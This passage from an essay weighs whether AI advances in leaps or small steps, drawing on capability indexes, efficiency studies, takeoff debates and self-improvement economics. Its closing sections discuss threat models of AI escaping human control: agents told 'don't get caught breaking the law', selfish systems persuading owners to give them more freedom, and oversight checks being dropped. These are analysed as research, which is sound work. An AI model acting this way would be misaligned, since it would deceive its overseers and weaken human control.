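| o1 | December 2024 | 136.56 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 17% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 130.00 | 135.85 | 5.85 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 150.48 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 8% |

OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They account for 2 of the 22 steps and about a third of the gain.

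The size of the jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the rate used. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, the record rose by about 3.3 points a year. It then rose by 12.7 points in the six months to o1, which reached its score about 3.4 years earlier than it would have at the previous rate. But after o1 the record rose by nearly 14 points a year, and at that rate o1 was only about five months early. The reasoning models therefore look like a leap when compared with the earlier rate, but like the start of a faster trend when compared with the later one.

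Release timing also affects the size of a step. In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that scored 134.3. If it had come out six weeks earlier, o1-preview would have beaten the record by 1.5 points instead of 5.9, but the step to o1 would have been the same size.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for o1-preview (132.4 to 141.8) overlaps with its range for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (127.3 to 137.5). Some of the error may be common to both models and cancel out in a comparison, but the exact size of the gap is still very uncertain.

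The index also depends on how Epoch AI fits it and which tests it includes. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and science, where working through problems in writing helps most, so an index with fewer mathematics and science tests would probably show smaller steps in late 2024.

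Changing the two fixed points would stretch or shrink every step equally without changing its share of the total gain, but a curved scale would change the shares. If, for illustration, a model's economic value doubled with every 10 points, the release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 would account for 23% of the total gain in value, and all the progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 would account for only 18%.

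For some releases, the indexes differ on whether there was a step at all. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the Capabilities Index in September 2026, with 166 points. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the model second on its own index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The size of the steps also depends on which products are counted. Epoch AI has compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while noting that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement. On the Capabilities Index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 24 points, or 68% of the gain up to GPT-5.5 Pro. Someone who tried only those two models would remember a large jump, although OpenAI and other companies had released many models in between.

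### Reasoning models

The steps are fewer and larger if we count ideas instead of models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from training after the base model was complete, mainly from more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If that account is right, several of the 22 records came from applying one idea more extensively.

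Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help to isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, builds on DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took only about 6% more training computation than V3 but scored 6.7 points higher, which is a large step in design. However, an update of V3 released two months after R1 scored 4 points more than the original V3 with no increase in estimated computation. The update was not a reasoning model, although DeepSeek may have used what it had learned from R1. Better training of an ordinary model could therefore close more than half of the gap.

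The idea also depended on years of gradual work. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward without it. If a model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training will have nothing to strengthen. If it solves the problem once in twenty attempts, a thousand attempts will produce about 50 successes to learn from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time.

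Developers improved ordinary chatbots for paying customers until a new kind of training became worthwhile. This is much like the evolution of EQU in Avida, where simpler operations supplied the parts for a much more valuable one. A jump in scores is therefore compatible with a path of small, useful steps. But the jump is not evidence for blind variation, because OpenAI's researchers expected longer reasoning to help.

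The same Epoch AI article roughly estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times more training computation. These models also write far more tokens per answer, so some of the gain comes from using more computation on each question. Comparing only training computation would therefore overstate the improvement in design.

### The transformer

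The transformer, a network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is an earlier candidate for a large step. Nearly all large language models now use it. It largely replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones.

The first large study of progress in language models treated it as smooth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. They predicted a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of weights N, its amount of training data D and its year of publication t:

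L = A × e^(−at)/N^α + B × e^(−bt)/D^β.

The terms e^(−at) and e^(−bt) represent better methods, which reduce the loss even if N and D stay the same. Under this model, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

The formula assumes methods improve at a constant rate, so it can't reveal a jump. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of a larger model or more data could change, for instance with a new architecture. These versions fitted the data about as well, so the historical record alone could not show whether progress had been steady or uneven.

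In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the savings were small. Moving the operation that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range had cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.87, a better rule for adjusting the weights by 1.67, a newer way of marking word order by 1.44, and a newer function inside each layer by 1.17. The choice among common schedules for slowing the learning made a difference of less than 5%.

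The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four later improvements to the transformer gives a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four at once increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33. Putting one old part into a modern network can reduce efficiency more than using a complete set of old parts that suit one another. In these small tests, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer, while multiplying the separate results gives 21.7.

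The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, C. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model could get its loss below about 1.9, and found that the rest of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. For the same loss, the LSTM therefore needs more computation than the transformer by a factor proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

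Each tenfold increase in the computing budget C makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. The estimated advantage at 2017 budgets is about 77-fold.

Computing budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so a 77-fold increase in computation equals roughly three years of growth. Giving an LSTM that much more computation would remove about a quarter of its loss above 1.9. How large the step seems therefore depends on the measure.

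Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of about 10^22 FLOP. Another change that mattered more at large scale was a new balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation use about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found it better to increase both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. The shares in the table are based on the logarithms of the savings in computation, because those savings multiply.

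| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| New balance of weights and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

So two changes account for 88% of a total compute saving of about 3,360 times. This is the best evidence that AI has advanced by large steps, but it rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the compute budget of 2023 was nearly 100,000 times larger than that of the experiments. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anything between 485 and 35,860 times, although the same two changes still supply most of it. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Their total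 is also 6.5 times smaller than the saving of 22,000 times implied by Ho and colleagues' trend, which leaves room for many small improvements that nobody tested.

The idea behind the transformer was a smaller break from earlier work than these figures suggest. Researchers had been adding attention, the mechanism that compares tokens, to translation networks since 2014. The 2017 design kept attention and removed the part that read one token at a time, so it also made better use of GPUs. Engineers made that change on purpose, and it was useful immediately.

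An architecture whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss it for that reason. A laboratory that keeps whatever wins small experiments would drop such an architecture, and would also keep some designs that stop helping in larger models.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, which may matter more than anything they tested. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests.

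Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newer text came from much larger scrapes of the web, and its makers had filtered it more carefully, in some cases with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

These improvements look like many modest steps, amounting to a factor of about 1.5 a year for data and 1.24 for recipes. But the Pile, a collection that added patents, program code and scientific papers, did worse than the older text on these tests, perhaps because knowledge of ordinary English prose helps on them. One of the newer recipes also did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although noise may explain it.

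Patel and Han conclude that gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the yearly rate they report for both together compounds to a saving of about 15 times over six years, much less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times. The savings from the parts of the transformer do not simply multiply either.

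Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poor text too. Patel and Han also argue that many improvements to recipes mattered because they kept large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments cannot measure. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Progress at a small scale looks like the steady improvement of data, while much of the progress at a large scale may come from a few designs that made bigger models worth training.

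### More computation or better designs

A company that buys ten times as many chips and trains the same design on them usually gets a better model without choosing among designs. Selection can't explain this part of AI's progress, even if it looks smooth on a graph.

Researchers separate the contributions of computation and efficiency using "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Gundlach and colleagues summarise earlier work as finding that, in the decade or so to 2023, computation grew by a factor of about 10^7 and efficiency by about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounted for 62% of the growth in effective compute, or 66% using Gundlach and colleagues' own figure of 3,360 for efficiency.

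The split is less clean than these percentages suggest, because some designs make better use of extra computation than others. On the curves above, a thousand times more computation removes 37% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 47% of the transformer's. The extra ten percentage points require both the new design and the new chips. For the same reason, a company that adds only computation can appear to be improving its methods. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

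More computation does not guarantee a record either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with about 18 times GPT-4's computation. GPT-4.5 scored 11.8 points more than GPT-4 but 5.1 fewer than o1, which was already on sale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4 by 13.9 points with about a sixth of GPT-4's training computation. Design, data and further training must explain that difference, although R1's developers could also learn from the outputs of earlier models, and R1 uses more computation on each answer.

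Some of the growth in computation also came from better designs, though of chips rather than AI models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 32 to a decade of Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. The remaining factor of about 300,000 came from specialising chips for AI, using more of them and running them for longer. Competition may explain why companies were willing to pay for this, but the extra chips would have improved their models even if every company had used the same design.

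## How fast selection and design can improve AI

Small steps add up quickly if each one gains enough and the next one follows soon. Animal breeders estimate the gain from one generation to the next with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that their offspring keep. The response, R, is how far the offspring's average exceeds that of their parents' whole generation. Suppose a herd's cows average 30 litres of milk a day, and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 36 litres and from equally good bulls. If h² is 0.3, the next generation will average 31.8 litres. The chosen cows owed the rest of their lead to good feed, luck and combinations of genes that break up in their calves. In the Price equation, this means every line of descent loses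 the same fraction of its parents' advantage during copying.

The speed of improvement also depends on how long a generation lasts. If i is the parents' advantage in standard deviations, σ is the standard deviation of the trait and L is the length of a generation in years, the yearly gain is

R/L = h² × i × σ / L.

With five years to a generation, the herd gains 0.36 litres a year. The farmer could speed this up with more varied animals, more faithful inheritance, stricter selection or shorter generations. AI developers can speed up improvement in the same four ways.

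| Lever | Dairy herd | Release of a new model | Automated program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation (σ) | Genes already in the herd | Ideas from staff, papers and rivals | Random mutations, or changes a language model proposes |
| Fidelity (h²) | Low for milk | Exact for copied weights, loose for methods | Exact for code, but noisy tests pick some lucky programs |
| Strength of selection (i) | Limited, because a cow has few calves | Few rival companies, but many candidates inside each | From about a hundred candidates to trillions |
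| Generation (L) | About five years | Weeks or months | Hours or less |

Stricter selection has diminishing returns. If designs vary along a bell curve, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 is about 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. Testing 1,000 designs instead of 10 therefore only about doubles the gain per generation. Halving the length of a generation would also double the gain over a given period, but it leaves less time for testing, which can lower h². In the earlier leaderboard example, h² could be no more than 0.5 because half the variance in scores came from luck and special preparation.

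Competition for customers probably does the most to shorten generations, since a company that waits can lose its lead within weeks. It strengthens selection less, because the best of three companies is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above their mean, while the best of the 27 versions that Meta tested privately would be about 2 above. Leaderboards strengthen selection for high scores but can make those scores a less reliable measure of quality. Competition for investors adds variation when it funds unusual approaches, but copying the leader removes variation. Automated search mainly shortens generations and produces more candidates.

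Generation length can't explain everything, though. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in two weeks, or one about every four hours. Lenski's bacteria also had a generation about every four hours, and they took 15 years to evolve citrate use. (The comparison is loose, because many of the 80 rounds started from older agents.) The agents improved faster largely because a language model proposed changes that it had some reason to expect would help. The breeder's equation leaves this out, but one can add a term m for the average improvement in a new design before any selection:

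yearly gain = (h²S + m) / L.

Random mutation usually makes m negative, but a good engineer can make it positive. The weak claim depends on m as well as on selection, and a program that proposed better changes each year would raise m even if competition did not increase.

### One project or many firms

If AI helps to improve AI, one project might use its improvements to pull far ahead of everybody else. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, in blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought it likely that some AI would "go FOOM", meaning a local increase in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson later criticised a version of the scenario in which a single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale (quoted in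 Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

Hanson based his case on how tools improve one another. He imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

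Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. By 1968, Engelbart's team had built and demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

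Hanson expected a leader's advantage to be small when quality depends on many minor choices and competitors can learn what the leader is doing. He also thought that intelligence resembled an economy with many industries, so one key insight would not make an AI better at everything. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he cited Google, whose software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the whole economy.

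Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, to Hanson's list of factors. A better computer mouse helps an engineer a little but leaves the engineer's brain the same, while an AI that rewrote its own thinking would change the system doing the improving. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that such a loop should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", because steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

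The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, looks like Hanson's picture of progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one engineer.

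Improvements have also spread quickly between companies, as Hanson expected, with the best open models only months behind the best closed ones. He was less accurate about specialised skills, since one language model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and draft legal letters, and better training often improves many of these skills at once. Three companies have also produced all the recent record-setting models, far fewer than his comparison with the whole economy suggests. A company with a large enough research lead might therefore gain an advantage in many industries at the same time, though so far none has kept such a lead for long.

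### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to transform the world gradually, but not slowly. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. The most advanced system would then enter a world that weaker systems had already changed.

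Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows at about 3% a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in world output in modern economic history. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years without a sudden jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* also warns that a "slow" takeoff can be fast, and reports Tom Davidson's estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them.

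The definition leaves open whether takeoff will be slow. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In an exchange published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that earlier versions of a technology usually exist but denied that they have nearly as much effect as later ones. In his view, 95% of the technology can produce much less than 10% of the impact. A nuclear reactor just below the critical point produces little useful power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not working aircraft that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength.

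He also expected law and bureaucracy to hide the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely helps if approval takes months. World output could then stay on its old trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

The evidence so far fits part of each account. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, as Yudkowsky's point about delays would predict. Yet AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so weaker systems are useful enough to sell, as Christiano expected. Neither observation tests the two men's predictions about much more capable AI, on which they disagree most.

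### The human leap

Both sides treated the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best historical case for a sudden leap. Chimpanzees have most of our brain design but far less than 10% of our technology. Humans evolved while making flint tools and outwitting each other, and later built nuclear power stations with much the same brains. Yudkowsky concluded that some modest change in design can make a mind general enough to master many unfamiliar subjects at once.

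Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for having descendants, not for technology, and that a trait can change suddenly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each model useful, so usefulness should rise more evenly. AI Impacts' survey gives this some support, since it found that jumps were less common in how well a product did its main job than in single features.

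Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Evolution selected for something other than usefulness, but that does not show how AI will improve when people aim at usefulness directly. His own inference also has a gap. Human evolution shows that a small genetic change can have a very large effect, but not that a similarly small change to a present AI system would, especially since developers already train these systems on a very wide range of subjects.

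In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues more specifically that the human leap came from culture. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden rise in an AI's abilities across many fields.) Most of what an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and its species improves only through slow genetic change. Once people could teach one another, each generation could build on what the last had learned.

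In Pope's rough calculation, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of this learning, it still passes on about 120,000 updates' worth in the time evolution takes to make one. The brain could therefore improve smoothly while its effects on the world grew explosively.

In Pope's view, AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers put a large part of their computing into one big model, rather than training a system through billions of steps, adjusting its design once and deleting everything it learned. He doubted that all the computation OpenAI used to tune GPT-4's design would have matched the final training run. Later evidence suggests he underestimated the share that goes to tuning. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used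 for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. But even if OpenAI could recover the other 90%, it would have only ten times as much computing for final runs, far short of a billion times as much.

There may be other bottlenecks that developers haven't noticed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* says that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching, and asks whether people will pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One candidate is letting models learn while in use. Most deployed models keep their weights fixed, so whatever a copy works out during a task is lost unless somebody saves it for later training or puts it in the system's notes. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI research system might discover an efficient way for models to update their weights while they work.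 That would be more like the start of culture than an ordinary gain in efficiency, though companies already recover some of this learning by training on records of use.

Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought AI could speed up its own development by contributing to AI research or by seeking out useful new training data. He expected either to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. This answers the argument from evolution, but the strength of these two feedback loops still has to be measured.

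### Task horizons

METR measures the pace of AI progress with a "time horizon", an estimate of the length of task on which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

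METR's figures imply that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the second by 17. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about a sevenfold increase each year, for a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success on 80% of attempts.

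METR's tests have since become too easy to show whether the trend is changing. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements beyond 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and real jobs often have vaguer goals and less reliable feedback than the tests, so the model may not be able to replace a person for two working days.

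Up to that limit, the trend looks more like Christiano's steep curve than a leap. But the acceleration from 2024 is not good evidence that AI was improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. More chips and better training methods, including those behind the reasoning models, are more likely causes of the early acceleration.

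### AI in its makers' research

By 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, according to figures from the company's *When AI builds itself* cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Engineers there were also merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a program can write many lines that add little.

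Other figures measure research more directly. Anthropic compared models' choices about how to continue a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so a change in how they judge such work could account for some of the rise.

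OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, and guesses that the steep rise after July came from access to a new model. The spending shows that OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

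Direct tests have been less impressive. In METR's comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models started from a highly optimised record and could each spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, their contributions were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. Such agents could make many improvements quickly at first, then slow down as the easy ones run out.

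### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Companies have been hiring more researchers and buying more chips, so fast progress alone does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would accelerate if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Let E be the combined strength of all the feedback, so that a 1% rise in A makes new improvements arrive E% faster. If E stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

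| Strength of feedback (E) | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 22 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 16 days |

Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires an exact balance, but if E is close to 1, the loop speeds up or slows down only gradually. At an E of 1.1, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 15 years, but its first few doublings would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. A self-improving AI could therefore meet the mathematical definition of an explosion and still take years to start improving rapidly.

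To estimate whether AI has crossed the line, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this ratio at 1.
2. **The gain in ability from efficiency.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **The gain in research from ability.** This is the extra research effort, as a proportion, that one more index point makes possible.

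The product must exceed 1, so the third quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, compounded. This assumes the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude, and the 16 points by which the company's best model had improved since February 2025. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

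But small changes to the inputs could reverse the result. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. However, the tenfold estimate fits poorly with their other figures, because a gain that large would by itself add about 15 index points a year. The record has recently risen by about 14 points a year, and much of that came from more computation. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the feedback was getting stronger, so the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

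Even a loop that crossed the threshold could stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computation by 45%, and even infinite efficiency would cut it by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and expect them first where a program can easily check its own results. These resemble Hanson's bursts of mutual improvement. An AI might also become much better at mathematics and optimising code without improving as much at work that is harder to measure.

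Chips and data could be bottlenecks too. If research needs experiments, a million AIs doing research will spend much of their time waiting for computers. If the best new designs are useful only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, discovering more of them will not help much until somebody buys the chips to use them.

Market competition also matters because more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pay for the chips and data needed to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic feedback loops to work more slowly than improvements in software, but the loops can relieve bottlenecks that software cannot. A project that hid its improvements, as UberTool does, would lose the revenue, and perhaps the investment, that it needed for its next round of growth.

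Forecasts differ widely. The median expert in an August 2025 survey saw a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters put the chance at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was bolder in May 2026. He thought it 60% likely that some AI could build its own successor before 2029, though this would not necessarily cause an acceleration. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists who worked on the model call the calibration "very loose". They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

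## Whether selected systems stay under human control

Faster improvement leaves developers less time to find out what else they have selected along with ability. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that much of it will be harmful. His argument has three premises:

1. Competition pushes companies and armies to weaken their safeguards and hand more decisions to AI.
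2. As human control weakens, natural selection may become a dominant influence on what AI systems are like.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. It would not be enough for some developers to build safe systems, because selfish systems would outcompete the safe ones. The process could also reinforce itself, since a selfish system might persuade its owners to give it more freedom. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

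### Does competition weaken safeguards?

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents goals along with limits, such as "don't break the law". A less careful company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the stricter agent can, and can also commit crimes that go undetected, so it has an advantage whenever such a crime is profitable. Human oversight disappears gradually. If people check an agent's work for a year and find nothing to correct, the company can save money by ending the checks, and its rivals must then do the same or keep paying for theirs.

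An agent with looser limits on breaking rules has an advantage only if breaking them is profitable on average. If breaking a rule earns $10,000 and the authorities catch one offence in twenty, a fine above $200,000 makes the law-abiding agent more profitable. Governments therefore help determine which agent competition favours.

Hendrycks also claims that competition has eroded safety throughout the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and were harder to understand. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb. But researchers adopted neural networks because they worked better, and a company with no rivals would probably have adopted them too, so this history is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks.

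Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that even ruthless competition need not produce dangerous systems. Aviation partly supports their argument. Airlines compete hard, but everyone hears about a crash, investigators can usually find the cause, and passengers and regulators punish whoever was responsible. When a chatbot gives slightly bad advice to millions of people, the harm is much harder to notice and trace. Competition may therefore strengthen safeguards against visible failures while weakening safeguards against less visible ones.

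### Natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks bases his second premise on Lewontin's three conditions, which AI meets easily. He illustrates selection outside biology with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because users liked its features, while Internet Explorer became slow and insecure and died out. Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. The example supports his critics as much as it supports him, because selection by users produced browsers that served them better.

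Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense includes dog breeding, while the narrow sense covers only blind selection, in which nobody decides which individuals reproduce. He shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, but his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection.

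The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems passed easily when Boudry and Friederich wrote. GPT-5 came from decisions by people at OpenAI about what to build and release, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with variations.

Passing this test does not make a system safe. An army that selects AI weapons for deadliness controls their reproduction completely, and people have bred some dogs to be vicious. Darwin also described a middle case between breeding and wild evolution, which he called unconscious selection, in which owners change a breed by keeping the animals they like best, without any plan for the breed. Markets often select AI this way. Companies decide what to copy and customers decide what to buy, but nobody chooses the overall direction.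 Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce results no participant intended.

They expect selection to remain far from blind even if AI systems come to design their own successors, because those systems would plan ahead. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes a similar view, modeling the process as a directed walk through a branching tree of possible programs rather than the random walk biologists would use. But foresight protects people only if the designer shares their goals. A successor that an AI plans carefully for its own purposes could be worse for people than one that arises by accident.

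### Does selection favour selfishness?

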